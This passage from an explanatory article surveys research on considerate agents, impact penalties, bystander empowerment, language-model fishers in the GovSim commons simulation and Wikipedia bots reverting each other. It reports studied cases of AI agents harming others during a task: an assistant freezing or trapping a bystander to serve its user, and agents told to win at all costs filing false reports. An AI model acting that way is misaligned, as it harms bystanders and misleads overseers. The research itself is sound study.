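| By Ann's door | −2 | −24 | **−13** | −24 | −17 |
| Between the two | −13 | −16 | −14.5 | **−16** | −16.5 |
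| Where it was | −10 | −20 | −15 | −20 | **−15** |

Each version picks a different place. Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern with six agents who share a doll. The average version put the doll near most of them, and the worst-case version put it where the farthest agent's walk was as short as possible. The losses-only version left it where it was because moving it would have harmed one agent.

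The losses-only version uses a starting-state baseline, which caused interference in the sushi test. The baseline can't cause interference here, because nobody else acts until the agent has finished.

A designer can also set a separate coefficient for each agent. In one simulation, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 if anyone treads on it. The acting agent walks through the garden if the owner's coefficient is 0 and around it if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces the third agent to go around too.

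Setting the coefficients is hard because agents may measure reward on different scales. A negative coefficient would produce an agent that tries to harm others. An agent that expects a bad score for its effect on others may postpone that score indefinitely by never finishing its task. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the agent receives a negative reward at every step, rewards are not discounted, and it is always possible to finish.

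### One key and a shared toolshed

The main experiments take place in a small grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Agents collect wood and a hammer and carry them to a factory to make a box. The factory is locked, and its one key can hang in only two places. Each step lowers the reward by 1.

When the agents entered one after the other, an agent with α₂ = 0 left with the key in its pocket, so the next agent could not make a box. A small positive α₂ was enough to make the first agent return the key before leaving. At higher values, it also carried spare materials to the factory and hung the key near the door where the next agent would enter. Beyond a certain point, raising α₂ lowered the two agents' average reward, because the first agent lost more reward by doing the extra work than the second gained from it.

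For agents that act at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues replace the value functions with a share of the rewards that the others receive at each step:

$$r_{sim} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\; r^{(i)}_j$$

The inner sum is an estimate of the reward that agent *i* received, since the acting agent is unsure which reward function *i* has. In the experiment, two agents entered by the same door. One learned with this reward, and the other followed a fixed routine. If the key was there, the second agent fetched it, then the hammer and the wood. If the key was missing, it waited by the hook near the exit until somebody returned the key.

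| Caring coefficient | Considerate agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the considerate agent 1 point worse off and the other agent 90 points better off, so any coefficient above 1/90 makes it worthwhile. With a coefficient above 1, the considerate agent lets the other use the key first. This leaves it 8 points worse off and the other 8 points better off, so the total is unchanged.

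The low threshold is an example of the problem of scale, because it depends on the 100 points that the other agent loses for failing to make a box. If that agent lost only 10 points, it would score −33 with or without the key, and the considerate agent would have no reason to return the key.

### Plans that keep other agents' goals within reach

An agent can also protect what others can do, without estimating the reward they would get from it. Alamdari and colleagues tried this in a mail room with one key, which five other agents might need. When the coefficient on the other agents' abilities was 1, the acting agent left the key in the nearest room, where two of the five could reach it. At 5 it chose a room open to four, and at 25 it chose the common area, which was open to all five.

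Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, developed this idea for classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Their planner gives each candidate plan a score and prefers the lowest:

$$\sum_{(G,\,i)} w(G,i)\cdot \big[\,i \text{ can no longer reach } G\,\big]$$

The sum covers pairs of another agent *i* and a goal *G* that *i* could reach before the plan. The bracket is 1 if the plan has put the goal out of reach and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the importance or the probability of the pair. A stricter version requires that *i* can still reach the goal by its existing plan, so that it doesn't have to think of a new one.

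In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross oil. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses them well, only one of these three goals stays out of reach. The raccoon still reaches the fountain, but by a different path from the one it had planned.

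Klassen and colleagues also tested a planner that changes as little as possible, the closest equivalent of a plain impact penalty. Across ten small problems, the acting agent could spoil 52 plans belonging to other agents. Ordinary planning spoiled 40 of them, the planner that minimized change spoiled 33, and the one that protected plans spoiled 11. In one problem, minimizing change put a goal out of reach that ordinary planning had left reachable, so even a small change to the world can greatly affect another agent.

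Protecting the animals' goals increased the time needed to find a route for the truck from half a second with ordinary planning to 38 seconds. The method also checks separately whether each goal is reachable from the state in which the acting agent stops. If two roommates each need the last egg, it counts both goals as reachable, although only one roommate can have it.

### Two considerate agents and one key

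In all these experiments, only one agent is considerate and the others follow fixed policies. Alamdari and colleagues chose this setup because a designer often can't make people cooperate. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same assumption and presents the method as a way to respect many people's values. The adaptation that did badly in the TurtleBot trial also planned for one robot at a time.

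The assumption fails when a designer installs the same software in every agent. With a coefficient above 1, the box-maker learned to wait because its partner always fetched the key. If both agents follow this policy, each waits for the other to fetch the key, and nobody makes a box. With a coefficient between 1/90 and 1, both go for the key. One gets it and later returns it, so the other can finish too if it has learned what to do when the key is missing.

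The blocking comes less from the concern for the other agent than from a wrong prediction of what it will do. Suppose both agents have a coefficient of 2 and predict each other correctly. Using the scores from the experiment, going first is worth −25 − 2 × 33 = −91 to an agent, and going second is worth −33 − 2 × 25 = −83. Each would rather go second. But every step in which neither takes the key costs an agent 3, 1 for its own delay and 2 for the other's. If both reach for the key at once, chance decides who gets it, and each can expect −87. When each agent reaches with probability *p* at every step, neither gains by switching if

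$$-91 + 4p \;=\; -83 - 3\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The left side is the value of reaching now. The right side is the value of waiting until the other agent reaches, which takes (1 − *p*)/*p* extra steps on average. The solution is about 0.31, and the agents together waste about one step. They waste about three steps at a coefficient of 10, and fewer than four at any coefficient. In the corridor, by contrast, the chance that both robots waited approached 1 as the impact penalty grew. Concern for the other agent limits the waiting because the delay hurts that agent too.

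The agents could also agree that one of them always goes first. But agents that learn separately may reach neither solution. Waiting is the better choice against any partner that takes the key more than 31 per cent of the time, so an agent that trains with an eager or erratic partner learns to wait. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem in a game with two good equilibria, where agents lose 2 if they choose mismatched actions. A third action does better on average against an unpredictable partner, and both agents may settle for it although it is worse for both than the good equilibria.

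No published experiment appears to cover two considerate agents that need the same key. Several come close. Rother, Weisswange and Peters, in *Disentangling Interaction using Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained an agent to do its own task and, separately, to raise the value that others can expect. It then combines the two, with this weight on its own task:

$$w = 1 - \frac{|A|^{H}}{|A|}$$

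|*A*| is the number of actions, and *H* runs from 0, when the agent's task calls for one particular action, to 1, when all actions are equally good. With five actions, the weight is 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the agent helps mainly when its own task leaves it free to. In a simulated kitchen, it finished its own dish and then brought a carrot to a cook who could not reach one. That cook finished far more dishes, and the agent itself about 4 per cent fewer.

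Rother and colleagues tested only one agent of this kind at a time, among up to four others that had learned only their own tasks. They also told that agent the others' goals. Two agents of this kind would probably both reach for the key, because making a box requires it.

Other studies give every agent some concern for the others. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) reports the result stated in its title. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by going after the stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others with a preference for fair outcomes, in games where everyone gains if all contribute to a common good. The altruism led agents to contribute, and the preference for fairness led them to match each other's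 behaviour. Agents succeed in both kinds of game by doing the same thing, but when there is only one key they have to do different things, and identical concern for each other doesn't determine which agent goes first.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Many AI assistants work for one person in a place that others share. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant looks after only its user. They measured empowerment, which is how strongly a person's actions influence where that person ends up. If four equally likely actions lead to four different places, the person has 2 bits of empowerment. This falls to zero if an obstacle makes all four actions lead to the same place.

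An assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$J_B(\pi_{ref}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0$$

where *J_B* is the bystander's empowerment, added up over time with a discount, π_A is the assistant's learned policy, and π_ref is a reference policy, in this case an assistant that acts at random.

The simulations used 400 randomly generated rooms, each five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each walked to a series of goals by the shortest path. One kind of assistant tried to maximize the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and tried to help the user reach it. Each row of the table covers 100 rooms and gives the percentage in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

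| What the assistant could do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

More powerful assistants did not always do more damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. They attribute the 96 per cent to the assistant treating the bystander's movements as noise that disturbs the user's progress, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The assistant that maximized empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop the bystander.

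In other rooms, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. This would not count as harm against an inaction baseline, since the bystander was shut in from the start. It counts as harm here only because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. The percentages therefore depend on the reference policy. They also depend on the rooms, which the generator built so that boxes could trap the user.

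As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment, which in effect gives each a caring coefficient of 1. They tested this in 110 rooms where a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those rooms and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly. There is no obvious way to choose how much weight each person's empowerment should get, and the assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do.

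An agent that protects someone's options can block the person it is trying to help. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), an agent rewarded for preserving another agent's choices blocked the entrance to a hallway that contained the other agent's target, because the other agent would have had few places to go inside. The first agent left the entrance clear when it looked further ahead. An agent using a rival method based on empowerment left the entrance clear when it looked one step ahead but blocked it when it looked three or twelve steps ahead.

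### Seeing the vat from the inside

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) have the agent imagine itself in the others' position, so it does not need to know their rewards. They combine this with a stepwise inaction baseline. Their test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 per step, but gets no reward for sparing vats or saving people.

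As in attainable utility preservation, the agent learns values *Qᵢ* for *N* random reward functions. It uses them twice:

$$R_{nse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\min\big(0,\; Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|$$

$$R_{emp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(Q_i(s^{other},a) - Q_i(s^{other},\varnothing)\big)$$

The first term, *R_nse*, penalizes the agent for reducing its own options. The second, *R_emp*, applies the same values to *s^other*, the world as the agent would find it in the other's place, and counts gains as well as losses. Up to a constant factor, the total reward is the task reward minus α*R_nse* plus β*R_emp*. Smashing an occupied vat lowers the total through *R_nse* but raises it through *R_emp*.

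With an empty vat in its path, an agent with only the task reward left 4 per cent of vats intact, compared with 99 per cent under the full method. When a person was in a vat off the shortest route, the agent never rescued them with the side-effect penalty alone, but did so in 99.8 per cent of runs with the full method. In a harder layout with nobody to save, the agent still broke a third of the vats.

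The agent could fall into a vat itself during training, so it learned from experience how bad it is to be trapped. If another agent's needs or abilities differed from its own, judging by its own experience would lead it to make the same mistakes as the kitchen robot that put the salt out of reach and ignored the allergy.

The child in the vat never moves, so the experiment doesn't test the baseline on an agent that responds. A second rescuer would bring back the problem of the key. Suppose two of these agents stand beside the vat, and each expects the other to strike it. Each then expects the child to get out even if it does nothing at this step, so its own blow would make no difference to the child. Neither agent has a reason to strike, and the child stays in the vat for at least one more step.

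## Five fishers and one lake

Agents that share a limited resource have an excuse much like that of the two rescuers beside the vat. If the others are going to use up the resource, one agent's restraint saves nothing. A penalty on marginal effects builds this excuse into an agent's reward.

Imagine a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month five fishers choose their catches at the same moment, and whatever is left doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Together they can take 50 tonnes a month for ever, or 10 each. One fisher's impact is the fall in next month's stock compared with a month in which it takes nothing and the other four catch the same amount as before. This is a stepwise inaction baseline with the others' actions held fixed. If the fisher takes *h* tonnes and the others take *O*, next month's stock and the impact are

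$$N(h) = \min\big(100,\; 2\max(0,\,100 - O - h)\big), \qquad \text{impact}(h) = N(0) - N(h)$$

### What ten tonnes cost

If the others take 40 tonnes in all, the fisher can take 10 with no impact, because the remaining 50 double to 100. A catch of 20 would leave 40, which double to 80, so its impact is 20. If the others take 48, even a catch of 10 has an impact of 16, because the lake recovers to only 84 tonnes instead of 100.

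The fisher therefore can't work out its own penalty without predicting what the others will do. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each tonne it catches and a penalty of 1 for each tonne of impact. Once the total catch has reached 50 tonnes, another tonne brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, so nobody gains by taking more. Any division of the 50 tonnes is then an equilibrium. Each fisher may take 10, or one may take all 50 without a penalty. The lake is safe in both cases, but in the second the other four fishers catch nothing, because their penalty for any catch would exceed their reward.

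Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and each fisher may ask for up to 100, with the stock shared in proportion when the requests exceed it. If all five ask for 100, each gets 20 and the lake is empty next month. Each fisher's impact penalty is zero, because the other four would have emptied the lake without it. Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't help, since the weight multiplies zero. This is the same bad equilibrium as in the example of the vase that either robot could break, where the Shapley value would have split the harm.

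The penalty can fail to deter overfishing even before collapse is certain. If four fishers ask for 20 tonnes each, the fifth can ask for 100, land about 56 and incur a penalty of 40. At a weight of 1, asking for everything is the best choice once the others ask for more than about 71 tonnes in all. At a weight of 10, that threshold rises to about 97 tonnes. Expecting the others to overfish can therefore lead a penalised fisher to overfish too.

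Looking only one month ahead can also miss a later collapse. Suppose the others take 48 tonnes every month, and the fifth fisher takes 10 once and never fishes again. The stock falls to 84, then 72, then 48, and in the fourth month the others catch the last fish. If the fifth fisher had not fished, the lake would have refilled every month. The one-month measure puts the impact at 16, while an inaction rollout of four months or more puts it at 100. When the others take 48 tonnes a month, any single catch above 4 tonnes by the fifth fisher eventually empties the lake.

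### The full lake as a baseline

A starting-state baseline compares next month's stock with the original 100 tonnes. The table shows the fisher's penalty under both baselines, looking one month ahead.

| The other four take | Inaction baseline, fisher takes 10 | Full-lake baseline, fisher takes 0 | Full-lake baseline, fisher takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
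| 90 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the last row the penalty is no longer zero, but it is 100 whether the fisher fishes or not. In every row, fishing adds as much to the penalty as it does under the inaction baseline. The full-lake baseline therefore gives the fisher no new reason to limit its own catch. It does penalize the fisher for the others' fishing, and the fisher can reduce that part of the penalty only by making them catch less, for instance by cutting their nets. This is the same interference as in the sushi test, though here it might save the lake.

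The full-lake baseline also depends on when the fisher arrives. If it starts on a lake that overfishing has reduced to 60 tonnes, 60 tonnes becomes the baseline. If the deviation measure penalizes gains as well as losses, the fisher then has a reason to undo any recovery.

### Apples and a time-out beam

None of the agents in the following experiments had an impact penalty. The experiments show how groups use up or preserve a shared resource and what helps them preserve it, but not how either baseline would perform.

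Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve agents to collect apples on a grid. An apple grows back faster when more apples are nearby. Its chance of returning at each step is 10 per cent with more than four neighbours and 1 per cent with one or two. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there until the next episode. Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network and could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

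An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In the group, the agents were clumsy for about 900 episodes and the apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, because the agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam. This left fewer agents active at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest eventually slightly exceeded its original level. In a run without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

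In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. That agent drove the others out of part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest. Walls made it easier to keep others out, and harvests became more unequal on maps where walled regions had a single entrance.

Perolat and colleagues explain the depletion by noting that even an agent that sees the problem cannot change the outcome by holding back alone. The same explanation fits the vanishing penalty. Their agents escaped depletion by blocking each other with a beam. A fisher with a full-lake baseline would have a further reason to use such a beam, since it would be penalized for every fish the others took that was not replaced.

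### Language models on the same lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that includes the lake described above. Five copies of a language model each choose a monthly catch in private, then see what everyone caught and talk about it. The fish die out if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, and a group survives if the fish last 12 months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

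Each model had five runs in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o survived in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other models never survived, and most of them used up the resource almost at once. These models date from 2024, and the fishery was the easiest scenario. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated only the fishery, and GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived every run.

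Talking helped the agents limit their fishing. Piatti and colleagues found that the more successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent when they could not communicate. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below what the lake could sustain.

The group was still vulnerable to an outsider. In one test, four GPT-4o agents spent three months together before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 per cent to 33 per cent. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

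Another remedy was to add a single sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a given amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It lengthened survival by four months on average. The most extreme case is GPT-4o-mini, which Curvo and colleagues tested. Its five agents each took 20 tonnes in the first month and emptied the lake when they didn't have the sentence, but survived every run and caught the maximum possible when they did.

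By 2026, some agents could reach this answer without being told the limit. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which five agents on this lake were prompted to consider how their roles and tasks overlap. Each chose to catch 10 tonnes in the first month without anyone proposing that amount.

Universalization changes the comparison that causes trouble for the impact penalty. A designer could charge each fisher for the fall in stock that would follow if all five took the same catch:

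$$100 - \min\big(100,\; 2\max(0,\,100 - 5h)\big)$$

A catch of 10 would carry no penalty, 12 a penalty of 20, and 20 a penalty of 100, whatever the others were doing, so the penalty would remain even when collapse was certain. However, a fisher could take 10 tonnes without penalty while the others took 48, and so start the decline that empties the lake in four months. The rule also suits only problems in which everyone should do the same thing. If the two robots in the corridor each judged going by what would happen if both went, both would wait.

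### Making up for one greedy fisher

Curvo and colleagues also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini, which tends to take 20 tonnes in the first month, before the agents have talked. The middle column of the table is calculated by assuming that each GPT-4o-mini agent first catches 20 tonnes and each DeepSeek agent 10. The last column gives the measured survival rates.

| DeepSeek-V3 / GPT-4o-mini | Stock in month two (tonnes) | Runs that lasted 12 months (%) |
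|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 / 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 / 2 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 / 3 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 / 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 / 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each mixed group had only a few runs, but the pattern fits the arithmetic. The GPT-4o-mini agents usually agreed to cut their catches after the first month's discussion, but by then the usual 10 tonnes each was too much. If five fishers take 50 tonnes a month from a lake of 80, the stock falls to 60 after regrowth, then to 20, and the lake is empty a month later. To let it refill in one month, they can take only 30 tonnes in total.

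The DeepSeek agents took less than their usual share when fish ran low. This is a useful kind of offsetting, because it made up for damage another agent had done. Four GPT-4-turbo agents fishing with one GPT-4o-mini agent did not manage this, and their lakes lasted 3.7 months on average.

A stepwise impact penalty would at least have reflected the change. A further catch of 10 tonnes had no impact when the lake was full, but it has an impact of 20 when the lake holds 80 tonnes and the others take 40. The penalty would not determine how to divide the smaller catch, though, and a fisher would get no credit for taking less than its share so that another could take more.

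### Quotas, prices and leaders

A quota limits each agent's catch directly, so it doesn't depend on what the others do. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compared several such rules for a shared resource. With GPT-4.1 Mini agents instructed to maximise total welfare, efficiency was 0.83 without a cap, 0.90 with a visible cap and 0.96 with a cap hidden from the agents. Some agents seem to have treated the visible cap as an entitlement. When agents needed less than 30 units, 16 of 256 requests matched the visible cap exactly, compared with 2 of 256 when the cap was hidden. Instructing agents to request only what they needed ended this behaviour and raised efficiency to 0.93.

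Congestion pricing, which makes a resource more expensive as demand rises, did best at 0.97, though this comparison was made only after the fact. It avoids the weakness of the marginal penalty because the price is highest when the resource is most overused. On the lake, the five fishers who asked for 100 tonnes would all face a high price, even though each one's marginal impact is zero.

An agent's goals could also include the instruction to take only what is needed. A fisher that wants 10 tonnes and no more has no reason to ask for 100, even if the lake is about to collapse. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an early set of test environments for safety problems, left out multi-agent problems because they were harder to specify as gridworlds. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) has since proposed gridworld benchmarks for several agents that cover both resource sharing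 and goals with an upper bound, such as having enough food.

Groups can also follow a leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of GovSim in which candidates propose a plan for the resource, the other agents vote, and the winner's plan guides the discussion. Each agent still chooses its own catch. Over six rounds with groups of eight GPT-4o agents, no group survived without a leader, while 53 per cent survived with a fixed leader and 63 per cent with elected leaders.

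Survival depended heavily on the leader, which the averages don't show. Groups with a fixed leader who cared about the group survived in 90 per cent of runs, and those with a fixed competitive leader never did. Some of this difference is due to the leaders' own catch, because competitive leaders took about 35 units a round from a pool of 100, when a sustainable share was about 6. Elections helped partly because voters consistently preferred candidates who put the group first.

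### Sanctions and laws

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied fisheries in which agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another and can vote on a common rule. They first simulated ten agents that followed fixed formulas. The fish stock lasted longer with punishment, and when the experimenters switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation collapsed faster.

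They then used language models, which had to learn from experience how their catches affected the lake. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or an agent starved. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor see how their peers were doing lasted 16 rounds on average. Seeing their peers' results raised the average only to 18, but voting alone raised it to 27. Voting helped GPT-4o much less, and its groups lasted 17 rounds with it. Some groups of smaller models that began with altruistic norms caught too little and starved, even where fish were plentiful.

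Sanctions depend on accurate accusations. In a simulated fishery adapted from GovSim, Ye and Steinhardt (*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, 2026) found that even agents fine-tuned on harmful data mostly reported real violations, because overfishing hurt them too. But agents explicitly told to win at all costs made many false reports.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents write their own laws. Five agents fish for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 tonnes a round to stay in the game. They propose laws as short computer programs, which can cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the world and shows the agents its immediate effects before they vote. Laws that win a majority bind everyone from then on.

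Rehm tested eight language models, with five runs each. On a lake of 100 tonnes, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a lake whose capacity shrinks to 56 tonnes, the fishers can sustainably take only 28 tonnes a round, enough for four of the five. There the share was zero without laws and 2.5 per cent with laws.

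A communal store of 100 tonnes raised the figure on the shrinking lake to 27.5 per cent, mostly by letting all five fishers survive. Giving the agents more time to reason produced the same figure, but every group that survived did so by expelling members. The law then serves the same purpose as the time-out beam and is open to the same objection, that it saves the resource by blocking somebody.

The agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Rehm varied when one such law would take effect. It passed in 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent who would be expelled at once, and in 55 per cent when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. Most voters understood the deferred version, since two-thirds mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. The preview shows only a law's immediate effects, so it misses delayed harm, as a stepwise penalty without a rollout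 does. A law that will expel someone in three months looks harmless in the preview, just as the 10-tonne catch looks harmless under the penalty even though it empties the lake in four months.

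## Software agents that undo each other's work

The fishers' catches added up until the lake was empty. Changes by several agents can also cancel each other out, so that the agents all keep working without making progress.

In a constructed example, agents A and B maintain the same web page and take turns. Each round, A adds a link if it is missing, and B then leaves or removes it. A gets a reward of 1 for each edit, minus an impact penalty of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. B has a starting-state baseline, the page without the link. It loses 0.5 for each edit still in place at the end of a round, and 0.2 for the time and computing it uses to undo an edit.

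B therefore gains 0.3 by undoing the edit. A then adds the link again, because every edit earns a new reward, and the cycle repeats forever. After 100 rounds, the agents have made 200 changes and the page is back to its original state. A has gained 50 and B has lost 20, so a supervisor who watched only their combined score would see it rise steadily.

An inaction baseline breaks the cycle if the penalty was B's only reason to remove the link. A would have added the link even if B had stayed idle, so the link is part of B's baseline. B loses nothing by leaving it and 0.7 by removing it (0.2 for the work and 0.5 for the departure from the baseline). But if B's task rewards it with 1 for each link it removes, B still gains 0.3 by removing this one.

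| B's situation | B leaves the link | B removes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Inaction baseline | 0 | −0.7 |
| Inaction baseline, and the task pays for removals | 0 | 0.3 |

An inaction baseline also does not protect an edit that A makes only in response to B, such as a spelling correction in a paragraph B has just written, but a stepwise baseline does.

The cycle also depends on how A earns its reward. If A earned 1 only for each link still there at the end of the round, it would lose 0.5 on every link B removed and would do better to stop.

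Researchers have studied two kinds of software agent that undo each other's work: bots on Wikipedia and language models that write code. In both cases, each agent acts on a rule or a picture of the world that leaves out the other agent, and one agent's ordinary work undoes the other's. Neither kind has an impact penalty or a baseline, so these cases illustrate only part of the mechanism and provide no evidence about how often a starting-state baseline would cause such cycles.

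### Counting reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's bots are programs that make routine edits, such as correcting spelling or removing vandalism. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, examined all edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 to see how often bots undid each other's edits. They calculated a hash, a short code, from the full text of an article after each edit. If a new version had the same hash as an older one, somebody had restored the older one. They counted this as a revert of whoever made the first edit after the restored version. To find the bots, they started with 6,627 accounts that had a bot-like name or official bot status, then narrowed these to 1,549 by checking the accounts' user pages.

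On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over ten years, compared with 3 times for humans. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese. These numbers largely reflect how much bots edit. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans', and the gap between the German and Portuguese bots disappeared once Tsvetkova and colleagues adjusted for the number of edits.

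Bots and humans differed more clearly in timing. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, whereas those between humans clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Some exchanges between bots went on for years. Bots were also more likely than humans to revert each other in turn. The preprint *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) reports that, among pairs with more than five reverts on English Wikipedia, the exchange was at least somewhat balanced for 52 per cent of bot pairs and 42 per cent of human pairs.

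Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained the links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the editions had slightly different naming rules and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. They also thought the conflict had since ended, because Wikidata, a central database, began to supply these links in 2013.

### What the bots were doing

Over 20 days in March 2013, a program called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to English Wikipedia. It was deleting old links between language editions that Wikidata had made redundant, and Wikipedia's committee for bots had approved the job in advance. By the hash method, this still counts as the largest recorded attack by one bot on others. A bot with a starting-state baseline would also have treated the deletions as damage, and would have put the links back.

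*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) opens with this case. Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset covering seven of the 13 editions up to the end of 2016. It contained 561,936 reverts in articles where one bot undid another's edit. They then worked in three stages.

The first stage measured the time between an edit and its revert, which had a median of 62 days, and the number of reverts in each exchange. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on the same article, and only about 1.5 per cent of reverts belonged to an exchange of more than two reverts.

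In the second stage, Geiger and Halfaker reconstructed individual cases from edit histories, approval requests and discussions. One case involved a page that forwards readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009 an editor renamed the article by putting spaces around the dash in its title, and Xqbot updated the forwarding page to match. Months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. The hash method counts this as one bot reverting another, although both bots ran the same code and did what their owners wanted.

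To go beyond individual cases, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts automatically, using more than 60 patterns that matched the short summaries bots leave with their edits, and checked random samples by hand. Repairs to forwarding pages and to links between languages accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles. They estimated that at most 4 per cent were genuine conflict, allowing for the reverts they could not classify. For a narrower estimate, they excluded routine work and counted only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. That left 3,007 reverts, about 0.5 per cent.

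These percentages don't apply directly to the earlier study. About two-fifths of the English reverts in the new dataset date from 2013, after the first dataset ends, and the move to Wikidata produced many of them. Conflict may have accounted for a larger share of reverts before then. Geiger and Halfaker also know English Wikipedia best, and nearly all the reverts they traced to specific conflicts were there, so they may have missed conflicts in other languages. But the main correction still holds, because the case of Xqbot and DarknessBot falls within the earlier period, and Tsvetkova and colleagues had also found that most of the reverts came from link maintenance.

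### Two real cycles

Some bots undid each other's work for no purpose. Mathbot updated lists of mathematics articles daily, writing each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened these links, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next update. The bots made 41 such reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. Their developers had no disagreement, and a developer fixed the problem after someone raised it in a discussion.

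This case is the closest to the example of A and B. Both bots completed their tasks every time, and neither had any information about the other. B's penalty in the example has the same role as FrescoBot's rule about links.

A faster cycle began in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots reached 41 reverts in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 across 15 articles. CyberBot II's edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources", so classifying the edits by their summaries alone would have counted the deletions as repairs.

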